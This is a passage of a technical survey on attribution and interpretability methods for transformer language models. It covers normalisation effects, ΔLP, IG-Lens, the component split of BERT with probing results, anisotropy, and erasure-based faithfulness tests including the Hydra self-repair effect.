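These sums use the frozen standard deviation of the final normalisation, but removing a component's output would change the standard deviation. In the normalisation example, deleting the sublayer output would lower it from 1.414 to 1.118, so the remaining terms would grow by 26 per cent.

Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Let $r$ be the running sum before the final normalisation, $c$ the output of one head and $W$ the output matrix. The head's direct effect on the scores is

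$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

which they compared with the vocabulary projection of $c$. Over 1,000 text sequences, the projection for the correct next token was off by an average of 49 per cent of the typical direct effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 66 per cent.

An earlier paper, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), found closer agreement between the two methods. For neurons that help GPT-2 compare numbers, the results differed only in magnitude. The two papers' findings are compatible, since a projection can identify the right tokens and still get the size of the effect wrong.

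Whether to freeze the standard deviation depends on what is being measured. When a component is removed, normalisation amplifies all the others, which partly makes up for the loss and can make the component look less important than it was. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) deliberately freezes the standard deviation to remove this compensation and measure what the component contributed. Recomputing the standard deviation shows what would happen to the scores without that component's output.

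### From scores to probabilities

A score has no meaning on its own, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the prediction unchanged. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Oh and Schuler use these to define ΔLP, the change in log-probability when they subtract one context token's contribution. Let $\ell$ be the list of scores for all possible next tokens, and $\ell_u$ the part of it that comes from context token $u$. Then

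$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell)\qquad P_{-u} = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell - \ell_u)$$

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}(u) = \log_2 P(y) - \log_2 P_{-u}(y)$$

where $y$ is the next token. A value of 1 means that subtracting $u$'s contribution halves the probability of $y$. A negative value means that the probability rises. Oh and Schuler found negative values much less common and hard to interpret, so they concentrated on context tokens with high positive values.

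The calculation needs only one run of the model, because it removes the token's contribution at the end. The frozen quantities still come from the complete text, so $P_{-u}$ is not the probability the model would give if run again without the word.

ΔLP values for successive predicted tokens can be added up to measure how much a context word matters to a whole phrase, since the log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The values for different context words do not add up in this way. Suppose that there are only two possible next tokens, and that words A and B each add 2 to the margin of the correct one, with nothing else contributing:

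| Contributions kept | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| A or B alone | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both | 4 | 0.982 |

Subtracting either word alone gives a ΔLP of 0.16, but subtracting both lowers the log-probability by 0.97. If each word added 10 instead of 2, subtracting one would give a ΔLP of less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, while subtracting both would still lower the log-probability by a full bit. A low ΔLP may therefore mean that a word contributed nothing, or that the other words were enough without it.

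The example also shows why we can't simply add up each word's contribution to a probability. The first word we add raises the probability by 0.381 and the second by only 0.101, whichever word comes first. The final normalisation causes the same problem one step earlier, because the effect of adding a term depends on the terms already present. To get contributions that sum to the total, we have to choose an order or some other rule for dividing the joint effect.

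### Adding up changes along a path

Integrated gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues used for feed-forward layers, provides such a rule. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) explains that this is only one of many possible paths. If the path adds A first, A receives 0.381 and B receives 0.101. Adding B first swaps these figures, and the straight line gives each word 0.241. The total is 0.482 in all three cases.

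Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, applies the idea to layers. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of the predicted token when the final normalisation, the output matrix and the softmax are applied directly to a hidden vector $h$. The path starts from a baseline vector $h_0$, the average hidden vector over the sequence, and runs in straight lines through the hidden vectors $h_1, \dots, h_k$ of selected layers, ending at the last. Each selected layer gets credit for the segment that ends there:

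$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + a(h_j - h_{j-1})\big)\cdot(h_j - h_{j-1})\,da = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral over each segment equals the difference between the values of $f$ at its two ends. When we add the segments, the intermediate values cancel, so the total is $f(h_k) - f(h_0)$.

The integral is therefore unnecessary. A layer's contribution is its logit-lens probability minus that of the previous selected layer, and Nguyen's default program computes it this way, without gradients. Nguyen says that, to their knowledge, the method is the first exact additive decomposition of probability across layers, but *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had already split a token's probability into successive differences, with a separate term for the final normalisation.

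The credit each layer gets depends on which layers the analyst selects and on the baseline where the path begins. The shape of the path between two selected layers doesn't affect credit, because only the endpoints enter the calculation. If the analyst leaves a layer out, its credit goes to the next selected layer. If the baseline already gives the token a high probability, there is less credit to distribute.

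Nguyen's example shows how much this can affect the interpretation. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has sixteen layers, answered a question with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." IG-Lens credited layer 12 with 0.959 of the probability of "capital" and identified it as the layer where the prediction formed. But layer 12 was the first layer selected, so its credit covers everything between the baseline and layer 12, and the prediction could have formed several layers earlier. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", 0.59 of the probability came from the last layer.

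IG-Lens also assigns no credit for preparing information that later layers use. A layer that collects the relevant facts gets no credit if the final normalisation and output matrix cannot yet decode the answer from the hidden vector. Nguyen accepts this limitation to keep the sum exact.

A badly chosen baseline can do more harm in methods that run the whole model along the path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient-based attribution method for language models with a version that integrates from all-zero input embeddings. The integrated version gave worse attributions because much of the path went through inputs unlike those the model normally receives. IG-Lens avoids this problem because the intermediate values cancel, but it still starts from an average that the model may never have produced.

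Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and recommend that researchers report the baseline and path along with the result. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

So far, the evidence for IG-Lens concerns its arithmetic. Nguyen checked that the contributions add up to the total, with errors of about one part in ten million, and worked through the Hanoi example. Nguyen acknowledges that this doesn't show that the identified layer is where the model's answer becomes fixed, and proposes to test this by disabling layers, but the paper doesn't run the experiment. If the method is right, disabling the identified layer should lower the token's probability more than disabling others.

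## What each component contributes in BERT

Mickus and colleagues published their four-term split in September 2022, along with experiments on which terms make up BERT's hidden vectors and what a classifier can learn from each. These experiments, all on BERT base and two fine-tuned versions of it, were the first evidence that the split is informative.

### Shares by layer

Mickus and colleagues computed the average share of each term at every layer, using the Europarl sentences from their regression test. The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention term never averages above 0.3, while the feed-forward term averages 0.4 or more in most layers. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and makes up 0.23 of the final vector. Since the four shares sum to one, the feed-forward term must make up at least 0.42 of the final vector.

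The decline of the input term fits earlier findings that the lower layers of transformers do better on tasks about words in isolation. Mickus and colleagues go further and question whether researchers can explain transformers by studying attention alone if it accounts for only 30 per cent of the embedding.

The shares only weakly support that doubt. The component split attributes each term to the sublayer that wrote it last, so the feed-forward term includes everything those layers computed from information that attention had brought in. Without attention, the vector of a masked word would contain no information about the rest of the sentence, and the feed-forward layers would have almost no information to process. The feed-forward outputs also pass through fewer normalisations than the attention outputs, which may have inflated their share.

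### Predicting masked words

BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so the first probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, tests which terms are enough for that task. Mickus and colleagues randomly selected 15 per cent of the word pieces in their sample. They replaced 80 per cent of these with a mask and 10 per cent with a random word piece, and left the other 10 per cent unchanged. This gave them about 108,000 vectors for training and 13,500 for testing.

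They tried all fifteen combinations of the four terms, first with the output matrix that BERT had learned in pretraining, and then with a new linear classifier for each combination. They trained each new classifier five times. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the combinations, averaged over the five runs in the last column:

| Terms used | BERT's own output matrix | Newly trained classifier |
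|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.08 | 15.06 |
| Attention | 39.64 | 49.28 |
| Feed-forward | 1.36 | 53.77 |
| Biases | 4.44 | 9.72 |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.78 | 53.69 |
| All four | 57.33 | 55.69 |

The attention and feed-forward terms rank in opposite orders in the two columns. With BERT's own matrix, the feed-forward term scores below the 6 per cent that always guessing "the" would achieve. With a new classifier, the feed-forward term is the best single term by 4.5 points, far more than the variation between runs, which is at most about half a point for either term.

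Adding the bias term raises the feed-forward score from 1.36 to 48.78 per cent with BERT's matrix, but makes no difference with a new classifier. This is probably because the feed-forward term contains a large offset, similar for most tokens, that the bias term cancels in the complete vector. If the offset added 20 to the score of one rare word at every position, for example, BERT's matrix would predict that word everywhere, whereas a new classifier could learn to subtract the 20. Mickus and colleagues report that BERT's matrix depends heavily on having both terms together, but they don't test why.

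The bias term alone scores 9.72 per cent, which is odd because it sums vectors that are the same for every input. The classifier must be using the scaling factors and means that multiply these vectors. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign that an embedding's magnitude carries some information.

We can also read the results the other way round and see what each term's absence costs. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the term is left out of the full sum:

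| Term left out | Share of final vector | BERT's own matrix | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.045 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention | at most 0.30 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Feed-forward | at least 0.42 | 22.1 | 6.4 |
| Biases | 0.23 | 24.9 | 0.2 |

The input term has a tiny share and hardly matters in either column. When BERT's own matrix makes the prediction, removing the bias term hurts performance more than removing any other term, but it has almost no effect when a new classifier makes the prediction. We can't infer either result from the bias term's share of 0.23.

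### Word senses

The second probe tests words with several meanings, using SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word. Mickus and colleagues dropped words with only one sense and tried two methods of predicting the sense of the rest. The first finds the five vectors of the same dictionary word that are nearest by cosine and picks their most common sense. The second trains a small network with a first layer shared by all words and a second layer specific to each dictionary word. Random guessing would be right 24 per cent of the time, and always choosing the most frequent sense would be right 57 per cent of the time.

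| Terms used | Nearest neighbours | Trained network (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 54.36 | 58.09 |
| Attention | 64.07 | 66.68 |
| Feed-forward | 62.45 | 64.62 |
| Biases | 55.40 | 57.32 |
| All except feed-forward | 64.44 | 66.69 |
| All four | 63.94 | 65.95 |

This time the attention term scores higher than both the feed-forward term and the whole vector. It beat the whole vector in all five runs of the trained network, but only by 0.7 points on average, and by 0.1 with nearest neighbours. With about 17,800 test words, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.35 points, so attention's lead of about two points over the feed-forward term is more secure than its small lead over the whole vector.

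One term can do better than the full sum. A classifier that sees only the sum can't fully separate its terms, so whatever the feed-forward term adds may act as noise. We can't conclude that BERT would distinguish senses better without its feed-forward layers, because the attention term includes material copied from their output.

Mickus and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on different terms mostly gave the same individual answers, except for those that used only the input term, the bias term or their sum. The attention and feed-forward terms therefore seem to hold much of the same information about word senses.

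### Named entities and fine-tuning

For the third probe, the task was to label names in WNUT 2016, a dataset of noisy user-generated text. Mickus and colleagues trained simple logistic regressions on vectors from the original BERT and from a version that had already had further training on CoNLL 2003, another named-entity dataset. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

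| Terms used | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 13.25 ± 4.37 | 12.83 ± 4.22 |
| Attention | 32.91 ± 1.55 | 39.28 ± 0.66 |
| Feed-forward | 30.76 ± 0.93 | 38.68 ± 0.95 |
| Biases | 5.07 ± 0.20 | 9.98 ± 2.91 |
| All except input | 29.20 ± 7.83 | 37.35 ± 0.62 |
| All four | 32.30 ± 1.14 | 38.52 ± 0.62 |

Fine-tuning raised the feed-forward score by 7.9 points and the attention score by 6.4, but did not raise the input term's score. Attention still has the highest average score after fine-tuning, and Mickus and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward term might be superfluous for this task.

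The evidence for that is weak. Attention leads by 2.2 points before fine-tuning and by 0.6 after it, and the runs vary a lot, probably because the training set has only 46,469 examples. Some averages also include a single failed run. With all terms except the input, four runs on the original BERT scored between 31.7 and 34.0, and the fifth scored 13.6.

Fine-tuning also changed the shares. Mickus and colleagues examined the named-entity model and a second model, fine-tuned to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset. In both, the input and bias terms have a much smaller share than in the original BERT, and the feed-forward term dominates the final vector. They also computed rank correlations between the original model's shares and each fine-tuned model's shares at each layer, and found that the attention shares had changed most. In the named-entity model, the changes were mainly in layer 8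 and above, while in the question-answering model the attention shares had already changed considerably in the first layer.

The two fine-tuned models did not correlate highly with each other, and Mickus and colleagues infer that the changes depend on the task. But they had only one model for each task, so some of the difference could come from randomness in fine-tuning.

### From recoverable to used

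Probes show what a new classifier can recover from a vector, which may differ from what the model itself uses. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's vectors and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found that how accurately a probe recovered a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

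*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for individual features, which are directions that a second network learns to pick out of a model's activations. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe.

A flexible classifier might also learn the task on its own. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word type a random label, trained the probe to predict those labels, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference can be small. In one case later reported by Voita and Titov, a probe reached 97.5 per cent on the real task and 91.9 per cent on the random one.

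Mickus and colleagues compared their scores with simple baselines but ran no such control. Their comparisons between terms are more reliable than the absolute scores, because every term has the same number of entries and goes to the same type of classifier. Low scores can also mislead. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the model. The feed-forward term, for example, scored 1.36 per cent even though the information was present, because BERT's matrix could not extract it without the bias term.

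The results with BERT's own matrix come closer to testing what BERT uses, because BERT makes its predictions with that matrix. But the matrix never received partial sums during training, so a poor score may only mean that the input was unlike those it was trained on.

Mickus and colleagues retrained the classifiers for the five runs but used the same pretrained BERT throughout, so the standard deviations don't measure how the results would vary between pretraining runs.

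### The bias term and anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's embeddings to point in similar directions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the vectors as concentrated in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity. Mickus and colleagues suggest that the bias term is part of the cause. This term makes up 23 per cent of BERT's final vector but lies in a small fixed subspace, so it pushes every embedding towards the same region.

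An idealised case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the bias term $c$ is identical for all tokens, that the rest of each vector is at right angles to it, and that the remainders for different tokens are at right angles to each other. If all hidden vectors have the same length, the cosine between any two of them is

$$\frac{e_s\cdot e_t}{\|e_s\|\,\|e_t\|} = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|e_t\|^2}$$

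which is exactly the share of the bias term. A share of 0.23 would therefore produce an average cosine of 0.23.

Real vectors don't meet these conditions. The bias term varies somewhat between tokens, and the other terms may have common directions too. If the feed-forward term contains an offset that the biases cancel, as the masked-word scores suggest, part of the bias term's contribution is missing from the final vector. One could test the proposal by subtracting the bias term from every embedding and measuring the average cosine again, but Mickus and colleagues don't report such a test.

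There is good evidence that anisotropy often comes from a common shift, whatever causes the shift. In 2021 Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the average from language-model embeddings makes them almost isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions. They attributed the shift to training, which repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare words in one direction. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites later research that traces the shift in the vocabulary's embeddings to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights.

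Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubted that rare words fully explain anisotropy. They found it in models that read characters or bytes, in speech models and in two of the four vision transformers they tested, whereas most convolutional vision networks were nearly isotropic. They then added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained BERT layer and found that the longer the vector, the fewer tokens the attention weights concentrated on. In a BERT replication, the average queries and keys drifted along the same line during training while attention became more concentrated. They propose that training favours concentrated attention and that the drift helps to produce it.

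The biases in BERT may still contribute to the shift, but results from a newer model show that a shift can arise without them. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and found that its token vectors share a strong average direction. In a late layer, the cosine between this average and the dominant direction of the vectors was close to 0.99. The average grew stronger during training, and both attention and feed-forward layers amplified it. Qwen3 has no bias vectors, so the shift must have come from elsewhere. In BERT, the bias term may carry a shift that the other components would produce without it.

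### Newer language models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 also compare attention with feed-forward layers, but they use different quantities. Csordás and colleagues found that relative output length dropped halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, most sharply for attention, and that the contributions grew again in the last few layers. They used ten mathematics problems and measured each output as the sublayer added it, so their figures don't show how much of it remains in the final vector.

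*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in PaliGemma, a model that takes images and text as input. For image tokens, attention accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the change in most of the eighteen layers. In the last layer, the feed-forward part accounted for over 80 per cent, after its length jumped from about 100 to 400. Before the last layer, these shares are more balanced than BERT's, but a long update can have a small or negative share if it points away from the final vector.

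*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) finds that attention and the feed-forward layer have opposite effects on effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions across which a set of vectors is spread. At the layer where the model compresses its input most, attention raised effective rank by an average of 5 per cent and the feed-forward layer lowered it by 7 per cent in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models showed this pattern on all three datasets.

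Gao and Gao split the label margin in Qwen3-4B into parts that also sum to a fixed total, which makes their method the closest recent counterpart to a share. Attention supplied nearly all of the margin and the late feed-forward layers reduced it, whereas in BERT's final vector the feed-forward layers have a larger share than attention. The task probably explains much of this difference, since the model had to copy a label from earlier in the prompt, and only attention can move information between tokens.

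## Do contributions predict the effect of removing a word or a component?

Suppose a word's term adds 3 to the score of the token that a model predicts. If we subtract that term from the final sum, the score falls by exactly 3, because the score is the sum of the terms' contributions. If we instead delete the word from the text and run the model again, the attention weights, standard deviations and activations all change, so the score may fall by more or less than 3, or rise.

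Subtracting a term from the final vector gives the expected result whatever the decomposition, so researchers can't use it to test whether the model's output depended on the word. Mickus and colleagues did this when they left terms out of BERT's final vector. To test whether contributions predict the effect of a removal, a researcher has to remove the word or component, rerun the model, and compare the change in output with the contribution.

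### The words that ΔLP picks out

Oh and Schuler used subtraction to study which context words a language model relies on. They measured the resulting fall in the next word's log-probability, which they called ΔLP. They tested the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M on English texts, including news articles, broadcasts and telephone conversations.

ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes, so it measures something different from both. For each predicted word, they took the context word with the highest ΔLP and used a regression to explain how high that value was. The regression started with the distance between the two words, the position in the text and the log-probability of the predicted word. They then added four predictors one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the fit most:

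| Predictor | Improvement in log-likelihood | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| How often the two words occur side by side, relative to chance | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| How often they occur in the same document, relative to chance | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Whether they have a direct grammatical link | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Whether they refer to the same person or thing | 26 | 0.12 |

Word association, such as that between "wedding" and "groom", predicts importance best. Its lead over grammar is probably smaller than the middle column suggests, because that column credits any overlap between predictors to the one added first. The coefficients in the final regression, which are on a common scale, are much closer together.

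Oh and Schuler also tried to recover grammatical links from ΔLP. For a word with two links to earlier words in its sentence, for example, they picked the two earlier words with the highest ΔLP. These picks were right 56.20 per cent of the time, against 29.22 per cent for random picks. Accuracy was highest for adjectives and the nouns they modify (82.55 per cent) and for compounds (80.44 per cent), whose words often occur together. But association between words can't fully explain the accuracy, because verbs and their direct objects reached 70.43 per cent, against 22.01 per cent for random picks, although their average association is weak.

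ΔLP was less successful at finding earlier mentions of the same person or thing. Its top-ranked word belonged to such a mention 38.21 per cent of the time, compared with 28.65 per cent for a simple rule that picks the most recent word with the same part of speech. For personal pronouns, ΔLP did worse than the rule, at 26.55 per cent against 36.80. It did well on names, which writers often repeat word for word. Oh and Schuler conclude that association and repetition largely explain the model's predictions on both tasks.

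These results show which words have large terms. Oh and Schuler didn't delete "wedding" and rerun OPT to see whether "groom" became less likely, so we don't know how well ΔLP predicts the effect of deleting a word.

### Masking the highest-ranked words

The usual removal test ranks the words of each text by their scores, masks the top $K$ per cent, and reruns the model. If the scores have found the words that the model relies on, the probability of its original prediction should fall steeply. The average fall goes by the name of AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve:

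$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p(\hat y\mid x_i) - p(\hat y\mid\tilde x_i^{(K)})\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat y$ is the class the model predicted for the full text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(K)}$ is the masked text. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull and lifeless film" a probability of 0.95 of being negative. Masking "dull" lowers this to 0.80, and masking "lifeless" as well lowers it to 0.40. The drops from 0.95 are 0.15 and 0.55, which average 0.35. A method that ranked "film" and "a" highest might average only 0.02.

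Modarressi and colleagues applied the test to DecompX, their method of carrying one vector per input token through the whole network. They used versions of BERT fine-tuned for four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). The figures are AOPC averaged over all masking levels:

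| Task | DecompX | ALTI | Integrated gradients | GlobEnc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.627 | 0.416 | 0.340 | 0.307 |
| MNLI | 0.703 | 0.515 | 0.579 | 0.498 |
| QNLI | 0.453 | 0.355 | 0.381 | 0.342 |
| HateXplain | 0.612 | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.401 |

They also reported the model's accuracy after masking, where lower is better. On SST-2 it averaged 40.80 per cent with DecompX's ranking and 57.65 per cent with ALTI's. They also trained a new model only on the top-ranked words, where higher accuracy is better, and it scored 92.20 per cent with DecompX's ranking and 88.30 per cent with ALTI's. When they kept only the 10 per cent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, the original classifier's accuracy fell by just 2.64 points from 92.89 per cent.

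Part of DecompX's lead comes from its use of signs. It gives a positive score to words that support the prediction and a negative score to words that oppose it. Masking the supporting words first leaves the opposing ones, which can flip the classifier's prediction. This is probably why accuracy on SST-2, which has two classes, falls to 40.80 per cent, worse than guessing. ALTI and GlobEnc give no negative scores, and neither do the gradient methods, which Modarressi and colleagues scored by the length of each token's gradient vector. These methods may therefore mask "but" or "brilliant" early in a negative review, which can raise the probability that the test is meant to lower.

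The ablations fit this explanation. Leaving the biases out of DecompX made little difference to AOPC, leaving out the feed-forward layers lowered it significantly, and leaving out the classification head, which turns BERT's final vector into class scores, lowered it most. But without the head there are no class scores to attribute, so that version ranked words by vector length, which has no sign. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the head and how much from losing the signs. Adding the feed-forward layers to GlobEnc raised its SST-2 score only from 0.307 to 0.326.

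AOPC depends only on how a method ranks the words. Doubling every score, or squaring the positive ones, wouldn't change the result. A good AOPC therefore doesn't show that a term of 3 has three times the effect of a term of 1.

### Removing words from language models

*DePass* reports a similar test on prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", and on sentences that the model must complete with the right name. The researchers deleted the top-ranked tokens, joined the rest, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. With Llama 2 13B, deleting the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered this probability more than deleting those ranked highest by gradient-based or attention-based methods. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

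This kind of test can compare rules for dividing the feed-forward output, which the numerical check cannot do. On the factual prompts, deleting the top 10 per cent of tokens changed Llama 2 7B's probability for the correct answer by an average of 80.8 per cent under the softmax rule, compared with 64.8 and 59.4 per cent under two linear rules.

In another experiment, the researchers put a false statement in the prompt and used DePass to find the tokens responsible for its effect. Llama 2 7B answered 57.52 per cent of factual questions correctly without the statement and 10.16 per cent with it. A linear classifier flagged hidden vectors that seemed untruthful. Removing the tokens at those vectors' positions raised accuracy to 25.68 per cent. When the researchers instead traced the flagged vectors back to the input tokens that had contributed most to them, and removed the same number of tokens,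 accuracy rose to 43.13 per cent. Tracing also did better than direct removal in the other five models on these questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, tracing did worse in both Qwen2 models. In the smaller one, accuracy was 51.90 per cent with tracing and 60.10 per cent with direct removal.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* uses a check called input flipping. Its method builds a graph of the model's components from one forward pass and passes credit for a prediction backwards through the graph to the input tokens. The researchers set the input embeddings to zero one after another, once starting with the highest-scoring token and once with the lowest-scoring. The result is the area between the two probability curves, which is positive if removing the high scorers first does more harm. They ran the check on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small:

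| Ranking | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup graph | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random | −0.001 | 49% |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP are relevance-propagation methods. Information Flow Routes works layer by layer with a distance score like ALTI's. It nearly matches the lookup graph, even though it gives no negative scores and produces the same ranking for every candidate next token. The check separates sensible rankings from random ones, but it isn't sensitive enough to show whether a method has explained a particular prediction.

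Small choices in the set-up can also decide the result. GPT-2's raw scores are around −100, and when the researchers applied AttnLRP to the raw score of the target token, it passed on only 6 per cent of examples. In the published comparison, they first subtracted the average score over the vocabulary.

DePass did much less well when other researchers tested it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* presents a method, LTP, that starts from the target token's row in the output matrix and passes that vector backwards through the network. At each attention head it divides the credit between the query, the key and the value, and in each gated neuron between the gate and the value. The word test replaces input embeddings by zeros and has two halves. In one, the researchers removed the top-ranked tokens, and in the other they kept only those. The score is the area under the second probability curve minus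 the area under the first, so higher is better. With Llama 3.1 8B they found:

| Ranking | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

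On film reviews, keeping the tokens that DePass ranked highest preserved less of the prediction than removing them did. The same happened with Llama 2 7B, where DePass scored −12.06. The paper suggests that sentiment is spread over many words and that LTP does better because it also follows the attention scores and gates. That could explain a weak ranking, but not a worse-than-random one. The cause may be DePass's softmax rule, which gives credit even to words that contribute nothing, but nobody has tested this.

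The ranking of the methods varies between models. DePass beat LTP by 20.50 to 15.83 on factual prompts with Qwen3-4B, and plain attention weights beat LTP on film reviews with Llama 2 7B.

### Is masked text a fair test?

Half a sentence or a row of zeros is unlike the input a model was trained on, so the model's prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing.

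The results in *DePass* suggest that this is a real problem. Under the softmax rule, deleting the 10 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores still changed the probability of the correct answer by 43.5 per cent on average. The prompts are short, so 10 per cent is often a single token. The average counts both rises and falls, but it is more than half the 80.8 per cent change from deleting the top-ranked tokens. The lookup-graph study also ran into this problem. It had to restrict its test to sentences where GPT-2 confidently predicted a content word, because otherwise two thirds of the targets would have been line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as context is removed.

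Modarressi and colleagues address this by replacing words with BERT's mask token, which appeared throughout BERT's pretraining. This helps, but pretraining masks only about 12 per cent of the tokens in a text, and the test masks far more. GPT-2 and Llama have no mask token.

Comparison with a random ranking is a more general safeguard. If zeros disturb the model wherever they fall, they do so under both rankings, and only the difference between the rankings counts. The near-zero result for random rankings in GPT-2 small is reassuring here. Still, removing some words may make the input more unusual than removing others. A sentence without its verb is odder than one without an adverb, even if the adverb matters more to the prediction.

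One can also fine-tune the model on masked text, so that inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes masking a random share of each text's tokens, anywhere from none to all. It builds on *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), which masked a fixed number of tokens. A statistical test then checks whether the masked inputs differ from the training data, but it can't prove that there is no difference, as the 2023 paper acknowledges.

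*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) goes further by deleting the supposedly important tokens from the whole dataset, training a new model on what is left, and comparing it with one trained after random deletions. If "dull" and "lifeless" give the same information, the new model needs only one of them, so deleting the other may make a correct ranking look wrong. To handle this redundancy, the paper uses a recursive version that masks some tokens, retrains, and ranks the remaining tokens again before masking more.

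Both remedies change the model. If the retrained classifier does badly without "dull", the word is useful for the task, but the original classifier may have relied on something else. Masked fine-tuning is the milder remedy because researchers then explain and test the same model.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers can remove a component without making the text strange, because they can change the component's output inside the network. Subtracting only its own contribution from the final sum gives its direct effect. Rerunning all later components without it gives its total effect, which also includes their responses. If the final normalisation is frozen, the direct effect is the component's vocabulary projection.

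The two can differ in either direction. Suppose that component A comes before component B, and that only these two affect a token's score:

| Situation | A contributes | B contributes | B contributes without A | Fall in score when A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B needs A's output | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B compensates for A's absence | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B erases A's output | 2 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

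In the top row, A has no direct effect, but the prediction depends entirely on it. In the other two rows, A's contribution of 2 is much larger than the effect of removing it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured the direct effect by projecting each layer's attention or feed-forward output onto the model's top-ranked token. To measure the total effect, they replaced that output with the same layer's output for a different prompt and recomputed the later layers. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts because the results varied considerably between prompts.

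They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it. In most layers, however, the direct effect was larger for most prompts. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where few components remain that could respond. Vocabulary projections therefore failed to predict the effect of removing a layer through most of this network.

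### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues traced the gap to changes in later layers. In one example, when they removed the attention output of layer 18, the direct contribution of attention in layer 20 grew, while those of most other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Wang and colleagues had described similar "backup" behaviour in GPT-2 small in 2022.

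The later feed-forward layers also partly compensated for the removal. In the intact model they lowered the score of the favoured token, and after the removal they lowered it less. They seem to lower a token's score more when earlier layers favour it more strongly.

Self-repair does not depend on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them. It appeared in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues describe their individual examples as largely anecdotal, but direct and total effects disagreed across the whole set of factual prompts.

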